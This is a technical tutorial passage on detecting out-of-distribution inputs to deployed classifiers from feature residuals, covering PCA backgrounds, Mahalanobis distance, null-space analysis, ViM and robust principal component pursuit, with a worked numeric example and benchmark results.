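# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to deployed models from residuals of learned representations

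## What a residual test does

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs to a deployed machine-learning model that differ in kind from the data it learned from. A residual test is one way to do this, using the numbers that the model computes internally on the way to its answer. An engineer first fits a simple description to those numbers for a collection of ordinary inputs. For a new input, the residual is the part of its numbers that the description doesn't explain, and the test flags the input if the residual is too large.

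A test is needed because most classifiers cannot answer "none of these". A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs ends in a softmax, which turns one raw score per class (a logit) into percentages that add up to 100, even when the photograph shows an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network may label the airplane with confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, although it looks like neither. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call wrong answers with high confidence "silent failures".

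In networks of ReLU units, a very common type, confidence can even grow with distance from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant inside each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays inside a single region. There, for almost every starting input, the gap between the top logit and every other logit keeps growing with the factor, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

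Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, but Hein and colleagues also measured high confidence on unfamiliar photographs. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average top confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct label. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later described an extra output class that provably prevents confidence from growing arbitrarily high far from the training data. The airplane with doglike features may not be far enough from that data for the guarantee to apply.

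When the test raises an alarm, the surrounding system can refuse, pass the case to a person, or fall back on another source of information instead of acting on the model's answer. Hein and colleagues mention a doctor who checks the diagnosis and a vehicle that turns to its redundant sensors. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that a deployed system needs a plan for its alarms that covers the immediate action, how to judge how serious the alert is, and how to repair the cause.

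### The running example

A *feature vector*, or representation, is the list of numbers that a model computes for an input at a chosen layer, commonly the last one before the logits. The engineer takes the feature vectors of a collection of inputs, the *reference set*, and fits a description of ordinary feature vectors to them. This description is called the *background*. In the simplest case, it is a low-dimensional subspace, like a flat sheet through the cloud of points.

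Suppose the feature vectors of ordinary inputs have 100 dimensions and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In 10 directions the variance is 4, and in the other 90 it is 0.01. The background is the subspace that the 10 wide directions span (principal component analysis can find it from data). Write z for a feature vector and Pz for its projection onto the background. Then

r = z − Pz  and  s = ‖r‖²,

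where r is the *residual* and s, its squared length, is the *residual score*. The test flags the input when s exceeds a threshold.

For an ordinary input, each of the 90 narrow directions contributes 0.01 on average, so the average score is 90 × 0.01 = 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If an otherwise ordinary input is displaced by 2 units in a direction outside the background, its average score rises by 2² = 4, to 4.90. With a threshold of 2, the test would almost never flag an ordinary input or miss the displaced one.

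Removing the background first makes small displacements outside it easier to detect. The squared length of the whole feature vector averages 40.9 for ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 18, so an increase of 4 is well within normal variation. In the residual score, the same increase is thirty standard deviations. But a displacement inside the background, however large, does not change the score.

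The threshold of 2 was based on the true distribution, which nobody knows in practice. Engineers instead choose a threshold using a *calibration set* of ordinary inputs that were not used in the fitting. Two rates describe how the test performs in use: the *false alarm rate* is the share of ordinary inputs it flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags.

An input is ordinary, or *in-distribution* (ID), if it comes from the distribution that the reference set represents, regardless of what the designer intended. Otherwise it is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked with a standard training set of 12,212 synthetic images for a model that finds the runway during landing. Only 7,868 of the images fell within the specified range of aircraft positions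 and attitudes, and they discarded the rest before training. A background fitted to the full set would have treated landings outside the specification as ordinary.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Inputs can be unfamiliar in content or in appearance. In *semantic shift*, the content is new and none of the model's labels is right, as with the airplane. In *covariate shift*, the appearance changes but the right label stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model built on daytime images and deployed at night, and they list blurred cameras and unexpectedly heavy fog among the causes.

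Covariate shift has no natural starting point, so someone has to decide how much shift makes an input out-of-distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, a network labels 94% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 80% after a brightness change of factor 2, and 38% after a change of factor 4.

Two inputs with equally large residuals can also call for different responses. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, whereas a rare European sign is within them but appears in too few training images. Both might leave a large residual, but only the rare European sign is a reason to collect more European data.

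*Near OOD* inputs closely resemble the ID inputs, and *far OOD* inputs clearly differ from them. Researchers define the boundary differently. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) counts a shift as far when every possible ID input is more than some fixed distance from every possible OOD input. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to measure distances between datasets, and sort these distances into near, mid and far. On their scale the house numbers are mid for CIFAR-10 but far for TinyImageNet, a set with more classes, so the label depends on both datasets. In the running example, a displacement of 2 units is easy to detect, but one of 0.3 units adds only 0.09 to the score, less than the ordinary spread of 0.13.

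The test described so far examines one input at a time. A *drift test* compares a batch of recent inputs with the reference set, and DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of a data-testing library, recommends running both. The running example shows why. If every input in a batch of 1,000 is displaced by 0.3 units, a single-input threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs catches only about 17% of them, but the batch average rises from 0.90 to 0.99, an increase of more than twenty times its standard error of 0.004. If instead one input in an otherwise ordinary batch is displaced by 2 units, the single-input test catches it, but the batch average moves by only 0.004, which is indistinguishable from chance.

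A background goes stale through *input drift* when the ordinary inputs change over time while the model stays the same, or through *model change* when altering the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), gives the same input a different feature vector.

### AUROC and FPR95

Published comparisons mostly use two metrics. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 50% is chance. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. For the displacement of 0.3 units, the AUROC is about 67% and the FPR95 about 83%. Real detectors can also do badly. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the model's own confidence had an average FPR95 above 60% across 14 image models.

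FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", a name that causes a lot of confusion because papers differ on which class is positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treated ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector misses. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines it this way. People who run monitors usually treat the alarm as the positive event, so to them a false positive is a false alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets its threshold to catch 95% of anomalous scores and reports the share of clean ones that trigger an alarm, although it cites Liang, Li and Srikant for the metric.

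Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that papers that cite one another switch between the two conventions without explanation. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the metric as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for ID and, in the same sentence, connects it with "false alarms".

The two quantities can differ greatly for the same detector on the same data. Suppose that nine in ten OOD inputs have the displacement of 2 units, while the remaining tenth lie inside the background and score like ID inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of that hidden tenth and almost none of the others, so the detector misses 9.5% of OOD inputs. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, it must flag half of the hidden tenth. That puts the threshold at the median ID score, so the detector also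 flags half of all ID inputs. A paper could report either 9.5% or 50% as "FPR95", next to an AUROC of 95%, so FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both treat the same class as positive.

### "Not covered" and "wrong"

A large residual means that the background does not cover the input's feature vector, so the model's accuracy on ordinary test data is poor evidence of how it will perform on this input. The model's answer may still be right, and the input may not even be OOD, since any workable threshold also flags some ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues stress that whether features lie far from those seen in training is a different question from whether the input comes from a different distribution.

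Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a model handles correctly its scope, and they distinguish "out of model scope" from "out of distribution" (OOD). The moderately brightened photographs are arguably OOD, yet the network still classifies most of them correctly. The same network misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images, even though these are as clearly in-distribution as an input can be.

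To measure how much the difference matters, they also used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts every ID input, and counted how many of the model's errors it stopped. Even when the OOD inputs belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the model had made them on ID inputs. Results were worse for inputs with changed appearance and for deliberate attacks.

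In most deployments, the share of errors that occur on in-distribution inputs would be far higher than in a benchmark, because OOD inputs are rarer. If a model misclassifies 5% of ordinary inputs and one input in a thousand belongs to a new class, a perfect OOD detector stops about 2% of all errors.

Dario and colleagues also point out that unusual feature vectors can come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary input incorrectly, and that the score alone doesn't show which happened. They would therefore reserve the name "OOD monitor" for tests on the raw input and judge feature-based tests by the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise counts a monitor as good if it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs come from.

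The renaming seems optional, but the measurements are useful. Dario and colleagues report the safety gain, which is the share of dangerous inputs (those on which the model errs) that the monitor filters out, and the availability cost, which is the share of safe inputs that it wrongly rejects. A residual test can have a high AUROC but a low safety gain if the model is mostly right on the inputs the test flags and makes its errors on others.

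## Fitting a linear background and scoring the residual

The running example started from ten known background directions. For a real model, an engineer has to estimate them from the reference set, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most. The procedure is:

1. Choose a layer and record the feature vector z of every reference input there.
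2. Choose an origin o (in ordinary PCA, the mean of the recorded vectors), subtract it from each vector, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X.
3. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of XᵀX. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions of length 1. Each eigenvalue, divided by the number of reference inputs, is the average squared coordinate along its direction, which equals the variance when o is the mean.
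4. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the background, and collect the others as the columns of a matrix R.
5. For a new input, compute r = RRᵀ(z − o) and take its length ‖r‖.

In the last step, Rᵀ(z − o) gives the new input's coordinates along the directions outside the background, and multiplying by R maps them back to feature space. The coordinates and the resulting vector have the same norm, so a deployed test can skip the second multiplication. Some papers score inputs by ‖r‖ and others by ‖r‖², but both rank inputs identically, so they give the same AUROC and FPR95.

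The procedure needs no labels or OOD examples, but the reference set must be free of anomalies, because PCA will also assign a direction to a large enough group of them.

Engineers in industrial quality control used this score long before deep learning. They fit principal components to measurements from normal operation and call the squared length of the residual the *squared prediction error* (SPE). Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) proposed one test for the residual of a single observation and another for those of a group, much like the single-input test and the drift test. They assumed a known covariance matrix, which is reasonable for many factory processes, but for a neural network the engineer has to estimate it, often in hundreds of dimensions.

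Control charts usually pair the SPE with Hotelling's T², which *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) describes as the standardised squared distance from the centre within the principal component space. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) calls the two complementary and recommends using them together. In the running example, for instance, a displacement of 20 units along one of the wide directions leaves the residual unchanged but adds 20²/4 = 100 to T², which averages 10 for ordinary inputs.

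### Which layer

The last layer before the logits is the usual choice for extracting features, and it often works best. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares the four blocks of a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on the 1.28 million photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With a nonlinear residual test (explained below), the average AUROC was 68% at each of the first two blocks, 81% at the third and 91% at the last. The paper attributes this to early layers capturing fine image patterns and later layers capturing differences in meaning.

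The last layer isn't always best, though. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) tried several layers of networks trained on much smaller images, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network, the PCA residual had an AUROC of 96.7% at the layer nearest the output but 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing, at the layer before it. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the layer nearest the output was the worst at 76.8%, and an earlier layer reached 93.2%. House numbers differ from the CIFAR images in texture as well as content, which may be why an earlier layer could separate them.

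Combining layers can worsen detection. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied Mahalanobis distance, a relative of the residual score, to BiT, a convolutional image network. The average AUROC was 86.6% with the last layer alone and 56% when they included lower layers. An engineer who wants to use several layers should therefore score each one separately before combining them. Ndiour and colleagues chose their settings using OOD images that they kept out of the test set, which helps if those images resemble the anomalies that the deployed model will receive.

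### How many directions to keep

A common rule is to choose the smallest k for which the top k directions explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 95% or 99%. In the running example, the total variance is 10 × 4 + 90 × 0.01 = 40.9. Nine wide directions explain 88% of it and ten explain 97.8%, so a 95% rule gives the correct k = 10. A 99% rule gives k = 60, which adds fifty of the ninety narrow directions to the background. Because all ninety have the same variance, which fifty are added depends on sampling noise. A displacement along any of those fifty leaves no residual.

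In this example, keeping too few directions does more harm than keeping too many. With k = 9, one direction of variance 4 falls into the residual. The average score of ordinary inputs rises from 0.90 to 4.90, and the standard deviation of their scores rises from 0.13 to about 5.7. The displacement of 2 units adds only 4 to the score, so it can no longer be distinguished from ordinary variation. With k = 60, the test still detects most displacements outside the ten wide directions, since few of them lie entirely within the fifty extra ones. Real eigenvalues usually fall off more smoothly than in this example, so a slightly wrong k does less harm.

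The same percentage can keep very different shares of the directions at different layers. In the CIFAR-10 network of Ndiour and colleagues, a 99.5% rule keeps 29 of 512 directions at the layer nearest the output but 239 of 256 at the next one, which leaves only 17 for the residual. The number of directions left over is therefore worth checking as well as the percentage.

For classifiers, Wang and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of classes, reasoning that each class occupies roughly one direction. If the layer has fewer features than classes, they recommend setting k to between one third and two thirds of the number of features. They used 1,000 directions for BiT and 512 for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their results changed little over a wide range of k.

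A background can also consist of one subspace per class. Ndiour and colleagues favour a single shared subspace when there are few inputs per class, many classes or no labels, and separate subspaces when the classes form distinct clusters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a version that uses only the predicted class's subspace. It improved the PCA residual in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on vision transformers. The drawback is that each subspace is fitted to only a fraction of the reference set.

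### The origin and the length of the feature vector

The background is a flat sheet through the origin o, so moving o moves the sheet. Ordinary PCA places o at the mean of the reference features. This works in the running example, but it can fail when OOD feature vectors are much shorter or longer than in-distribution ones.

With zero as the origin, suppose an ordinary input has a feature vector of length 10 and a residual of one tenth of that length, or 1. An unfamiliar input has a feature vector of length 2 and a residual of four tenths of that length, or 0.8. The unfamiliar input has the smaller residual even though its vector points in a much more unusual direction. Dividing each vector by its own length first changes the residuals to 0.1 for the ordinary input and 0.4 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar input now has the larger residual.

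Fang and colleagues found that dividing every feature vector by its length, in both fitting and testing, raised the PCA residual's average AUROC over four OOD datasets from 57.5% to 83.9% on their ResNet-50. They add that when lengths differ, the mean of the ordinary features is a poor centre for the OOD ones, so the projections are misleading.

Not every network needs normalisation. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 87.0% for an unnormalised residual, computed from a different origin, on ResNet-50d, a close relative of ResNet-50. The two experiments also differ in their trained weights and OOD datasets, so they don't show how much the origin contributed. But they show that "PCA residual on a ResNet-50" is too vague a description to predict how the test will perform. Normalisation also discards any evidence in the vector's length, so an engineer should compare the residual with and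 without it.

### Curved backgrounds

Ordinary features may lie along a curved surface, and a flat sheet large enough to contain a curved surface also contains empty regions where anomalies can hide. Kernel PCA deals with this by mapping the features into a new space and fitting a flat background there, which corresponds to a curved one in the original space. Fang and colleagues first normalise the features and then use the Gaussian kernel

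exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²),

a similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how quickly it falls.

The exact method requires computing the similarity of every pair of reference inputs, which is well over a trillion values for ImageNet. Fang and colleagues instead select 2,048 reference inputs as landmarks, describe each input by its similarities to them, and apply the usual PCA residual to a transformed version of that description. This raised the average AUROC on the ResNet-50 from 83.9% to 91.0%. Random landmarks gave 87.2%, so about half of the gain came from the choice of landmarks. The best landmarks were the training images the classifier was least confident about, which probably lie near the edge of the ordinary data.

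Scoring an input took about 0.2 milliseconds and 83 MiB of storage, against 16 milliseconds and 20 GiB for a search through all the training features. The extra setting, γ, needs care because too large a value makes every input unlike every other, leaving no structure for PCA to extract, while a very small value gives ordinary PCA. On a vision transformer, the same kernel test averaged 88.9%, below ViM at 89.9% and a normalised Mahalanobis distance at 91.3%, so its advantage on the ResNet-50 does not hold for every architecture.

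### Mahalanobis distance

The residual score gives every direction outside the background the same weight and every direction inside it none. Mahalanobis distance uses all directions and divides the squared displacement along each one by its variance. For a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

(This is the squared distance, which papers often call by the same name.) In the running example, d averages 100 for ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 14. The displacement of 2 units outside the background adds 4/0.01 = 400 to d, or 28 standard deviations, close to the 30 for the residual score. The displacement of 20 units inside the background adds 100, or 7 standard deviations, but does not change the residual score.

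Dividing by the variance is a weakness in directions where the variance is tiny. Suppose one of the ninety narrow directions has an estimated variance of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. A displacement of 0.1 units along it adds 100 to d but 0.01 to the residual score. If the estimate is right, Mahalanobis distance detects a subtle anomaly that the residual test would miss. If the reference set was too small or too uniform and the true variance is 0.01, a displacement of 0.1 units is ordinary and the alarm is false.

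If the features have no variance in some direction, Σ has no inverse and the distance is undefined. In Ndiour and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, the 512 features at the layer nearest the output spanned only 85 directions. The residual score avoids this problem because it never divides by a variance.

Classifiers generally use one mean per class and a single shared covariance matrix, and the score is the distance to the nearest class mean. This adds class information that the plain residual lacks, but it assumes that the features of every class form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. If they did, the feature vectors within a class would vary little in length, because a high-dimensional Gaussian vector has a nearly constant length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths varied widely in several strong networks, and that inputs with short feature vectors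 got small distances whether they were ID or OOD. Black and single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, so the test could accept them as ID.

To correct for this, they again divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. For one transformer, the FPR95 on a carefully cleaned set of OOD images fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 on five OOD datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models did not improve, and for two of those the lengths were already close to what the Gaussian assumption predicts.

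Normalisation also spread the false alarms more evenly. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary test images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. The benefit was less decisive on smaller image datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the normalised distance did better than the original in 93% of comparisons on convolutional networks and 61% on vision transformers, but it rarely ranked among the best scores.

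### A background from the classifier's weights

Null-space analysis (NuSA), from *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020), replaces the fitted background with one that the model already contains. The last layer of a classifier computes the logits as

l = Wᵀz + b,

where each column of W holds the weights of one class and b holds a constant per class. If there are more features than classes, some directions in feature space are perpendicular to every column of W. Moving z along them changes no logit, so the classifier can't distinguish an input with a large component there from one without it. Wang and colleagues note that it is possible to alter an image until it resembles no training image while the change in its features stays within these directions, so the classifier remains just as confident.

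In Wang and colleagues' formulation, NuSA divides the length of z's projection onto the column space of W by the length of z. A value near 1 means that nearly all of the feature vector affects the logits, and a low value suggests an OOD input. On BiT, this score had an AUROC of 95.5% for Texture, a set of close-up images, compared with 97.7% for the PCA residual.

NuSA defines its background without a reference set, so anomalies in such a set can't distort it. But the weights only identify the directions that the classifier uses, and ordinary features may also vary in other directions. When there are fewer features than classes, the columns of W normally span the whole feature space, so NuSA gives every input the same value of 1 and can't detect anomalies. The ViT-B/16 model that Wang and colleagues tested meets this condition, with 768 features for 1,000 classes.

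### ViM: adding the logits

The logits measure how well an input matches each class but don't depend on some directions of the representation, while the residual contains no information about how well the input matches any particular class. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the two by turning the residual into the logit of an extra class that stands for "none of these".

The first step is a new origin. Wang and colleagues look for the point at which all logits are zero, so that Wᵀo + b = 0. The shortest vector that solves this equation is

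o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. Substituting it gives l = Wᵀ(z − o), so the constants disappear and both the logits and the residual start from the same point. With fewer features than classes, an exact solution generally doesn't exist, and the formula gives the point where the logits come closest to zero in the least-squares sense.

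The next steps follow the procedure at the start of this section, with this o in place of the mean, and produce ‖r‖. Its scale has nothing to do with that of the logits. If residuals were around 1 and the largest logits around 10, the residual would have almost no influence in a softmax. ViM therefore multiplies it by a constant,

α = (average largest logit) / (average ‖r‖),

with both averages taken over training inputs. The *virtual logit* is α‖r‖, and on average it is as large as the largest real logit. The ViM score is the softmax share of the extra class:

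ViM(z) = exp(α‖r‖) / (Σ exp(lᵢ) + exp(α‖r‖)).

Taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1 leaves Σ exp(lᵢ) / exp(α‖r‖). The negative logarithm of that ratio is

α‖r‖ − ln Σ exp(lᵢ).

This expression increases with ViM(z), so it ranks inputs in the same order. The second term, the log-sum-exp of the logits, is close to the largest logit when one class dominates. It was already used alone as an OOD score, called the *energy score*. ViM thus ranks inputs by a scaled residual minus a measure of how strongly the classifier responds.

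Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier uses the features of the running example, where ordinary residuals have an average length of about 0.95. If the average largest logit is 9.5, then α = 9.5 / 0.95 = 10. An airplane with doglike features has logits of 10 for dog and 2 for cat, so the ordinary softmax gives "dog" a confidence of 99.97%. Its residual has length 1.5, so the virtual logit is 10 × 1.5 = 15. The score is 15 − 10 = 5, and the extra class gets 99.3% of the softmax. An ordinary dog with the same logits and a residual of 0.95 scores 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, and the extra class gets 38%. That 38% is useful only when compared with a threshold, and is not the probability that the dog is OOD.

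If the airplane's dog logit rose to 16 and its residual stayed the same, its ViM score would drop to −1. That is below the ordinary dog's score, so any threshold that accepts the dog would also accept the airplane. A confident enough mistake can therefore cancel a large residual in ViM. The plain residual test would still flag the airplane, since 1.5² = 2.25 exceeds the threshold of 2. ViM can also miss inputs whose feature vectors are close to o. Their residuals and logits are all near zero, so with 1,000 classes the extra class gets a probability of only about 0.1%, far less than it gets for a typical ordinary input.

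### What ViM achieved

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested these scores on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with four OOD datasets. Besides Texture, these included iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. The AUROC values, in per cent, were:

| Score | BiT, Texture | BiT, iNaturalist | BiT, average of four | ViT, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
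| Residual | 97.66 | 76.76 | 84.14 | 92.93 |
| Energy | 81.09 | 84.47 | 78.48 | 94.90 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.33 | 85.70 | 86.62 | 96.02 |
| ViM | 98.92 | 89.30 | 90.91 | 96.23 |

On BiT, ViM did better than both of the scores it combines on every dataset, so the combination evidently gained more than it lost in cases where a high logit offsets a large residual. Its average FPR95 on BiT was still 41%, so it accepted about two in five OOD images. On the ViT, ViM beat Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 percentage points, although it needs no class labels for fitting and takes less computation.

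Wang and colleagues suggest that ViM gained less on iNaturalist because the residuals there are less informative. On BiT, the average residual length was 4.65 for iNaturalist and 8.16 for Texture, with the other two datasets at 5.04 and 5.16. The four datasets fall in the same order when ranked by the plain residual's AUROC. This is partly by construction, since the score is the residual length, and it does not explain why photographs of unfamiliar species produce small residuals.

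The ViT results suggest that the cause lies in the model's features as much as in the images. With ViT, the plain residual reached 98.57% on iNaturalist, its best result of the four datasets. This model was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset with many more classes, so its features probably distinguish species that BiT's do not.

ViM has since lost its lead in broader tests. Across the 44 models that Müller and Hein tested in 2025, its average FPR95 was 41.9%, seven points worse than that of normalised Mahalanobis distance. In the 2026 revision of their benchmark, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found ViM among the best scores on fine-tuned vision transformers but generally not on convolutional networks.

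## Fitting the background by low-rank plus sparse decomposition

PCA finds the directions of highest variance, and a few extreme inputs can add a lot of variance to one direction. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reference inputs from the running example lie 30 units out along one direction outside the background, perhaps because a camera was broken. Although they are only 1% of the inputs, they add a variance of about 0.01 × 30² = 9 in that direction, more than the 4 in each of the ten background directions.

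With k = 10, PCA therefore keeps the outliers' direction and drops one along which ordinary inputs vary. New inputs from the broken camera then have no unusual residual, however far out they lie. The residuals of ordinary inputs still include a direction of variance 4, as they did with k = 9, and a threshold of 2 flags about 60% of these inputs. A rule that keeps 95% of the variance would choose k = 11, which corrects the scores of ordinary inputs but still doesn't detect inputs from the broken camera.

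A length check would remove these outliers before the fit, because they have a length of about 31, while ordinary feature vectors in the example have a length of about 6 and rarely exceed 12. But 800 outliers at a distance of 8 units would also add more variance than a genuine direction has, and a length limit strict enough to catch them all would discard about a tenth of the ordinary inputs. Robust methods are meant for cases like this, where outliers are hard to distinguish individually from ordinary inputs but together distort the fit.

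### Principal component pursuit

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, fit the background and locate the corruption in a single step. Let X be the matrix of reference features, with one row per input and one column per feature. They split it as X = L + S, where L is low-rank (its rows lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which is the background) and S is sparse (most of its entries are zero). The errors in S can be any size, and the engineer doesn't need to know where they are or what rank L has.

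The obvious approach would be to minimise the rank of L plus some multiple of the number of nonzero entries in S, but no efficient algorithm for that is known. *Principal component pursuit* (PCP) replaces both counts with sums:

minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to X = L + S.

The *nuclear norm* ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of LᵀL. The rank of L is the number of nonzero singular values. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. Minimising these sums tends to push small values to exactly zero, and it makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

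The number λ controls how heavily entries in S are penalized. It is usually set to 1/√max(n, m), which is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs with 100 features. With this value, isolated spikes go to S and widespread patterns go to L. For example, if a matrix is zero except for one entry of size a, its only nonzero singular value is a, so its penalty is a in L but only 0.01a in S. A matrix in which every entry equals a has rank one, with a singular value of a√(10,000 × 100) = 1,000a. Its penalty is therefore 1,000a in L but 0.01 × 1,000,000a = 10,000a in S.

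### When the split is possible

A matrix with a single nonzero entry is both low-rank and sparse, so its correct place is a matter of definition. To exclude such cases, Candès and colleagues require L to be *incoherent*, which means that its singular vectors are spread over many inputs and many features. Write L = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the singular vectors, and let r be the rank. The conditions are

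max ‖Uᵀeᵢ‖² ≤ μr/n,  max ‖Vᵀeⱼ‖² ≤ μr/m,  max |(UVᵀ)ᵢⱼ| ≤ √(μr/(nm)),

where eᵢ and eⱼ are coordinate vectors and a smaller μ means a more even spread. The quantity ‖Vᵀeⱼ‖² is the share of feature j's axis that lies inside the background. In the running example it averages 10/100 = 0.1. If the ten wide directions were simply ten of the features, it would be 1 for those ten, and μ would be at least 10.

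The condition on inputs matters for rare but legitimate data. If only 20 of the 10,000 inputs, all from a rare class, extend along some genuine background direction, then μ is at least 50 and PCP may treat the rare class as corruption.

S must not have low rank either. If all its nonzero entries were in one row, they could cancel that row of L completely, and the row could not be recovered from X. Candès and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the positions of the nonzero entries are uniformly random.

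Under these assumptions, they prove that PCP recovers L and S exactly, with a probability very close to 1 for large matrices, if

rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ min(n, m) / (μ (ln max(n, m))²)

and at most a fixed fraction of the entries are corrupted. The theorem says only that ρᵣ is some positive constant. For 10,000 inputs and 100 features, min(n, m)/(ln max(n, m))² is about 1.2, so ρᵣ would have to exceed 8 to cover the ten directions of the running example, even with μ = 1. PCP may still work there, as it often does in simulations outside the proven range, but the theorem gives an engineer little assurance for a feature matrix of this shape.

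The running example also departs from X = L + S because ordinary inputs vary slightly in the ninety narrow directions, and this variation is neither low-rank nor sparse. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) extends the method to noisy data by requiring only that the square root of the summed squared entries of X − L − S is below some δ. The narrow directions contribute about √(10,000 × 0.90) ≈ 95 to that quantity, so δ should be about 95. In practice the engineer has to estimate δ, which brings back some of the tuning that the fixed λ avoided.

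### One iteration of the algorithm

The standard algorithm improves L and S in turn. It also keeps a matrix B, which accumulates the error X − L − S from earlier rounds, and uses a positive constant ρ that controls the size of the steps. One iteration consists of three updates:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of X − S + B. Subtract 1/ρ from each singular value, replace negative results with zero, and multiply the factors back together to get the new L. This is *singular-value thresholding*.
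2. Move every entry of X − L + B towards zero by λ/ρ, stopping at zero, to get the new S. This is *soft thresholding*. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the entries 3.0, 0.2 and −1.1 become 2.5, 0 and −0.6.
3. Add X − L − S to B.

The singular value decomposition takes most of the computing time. *Transformed ℓ1 Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the method for noisy and incomplete data, and reports that the decomposition takes time proportional to n × m × min(n, m) per iteration. That is about 100 million operations for the running example, which is negligible, but about 5 trillion for ImageNet's 1.28 million images with 2,048 features each. PCA needs one such decomposition, whereas Zhao and colleagues allow their algorithm up to 1,000 iterations.

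Soft thresholding subtracts as much from large values as from small ones, so it also shrinks the genuine background. Zhao and colleagues replace the plain size |x| with

(a + 1)|x| / (a + |x|),

which is close to a simple count of nonzero values when a is small and close to |x| when a is large. With a = 1, a value of 1 costs 1 and a value of 10 costs only about 1.8, so there is less reason to shrink large values. In their experiments this was more accurate than the classic convex model, especially when some parts of the matrix were observed more often than others. But the problem is no longer convex. They start from the convex solution because the starting point matters, and they don't prove that the algorithm converges.

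### Corrupted entries and corrupted inputs

PCP is designed to separate out errors scattered randomly across the entries of X, but the broken camera corrupts whole rows, since each bad input may deviate in every feature. Whether PCP removes these outliers depends on how their direction relates to the coordinate axes.

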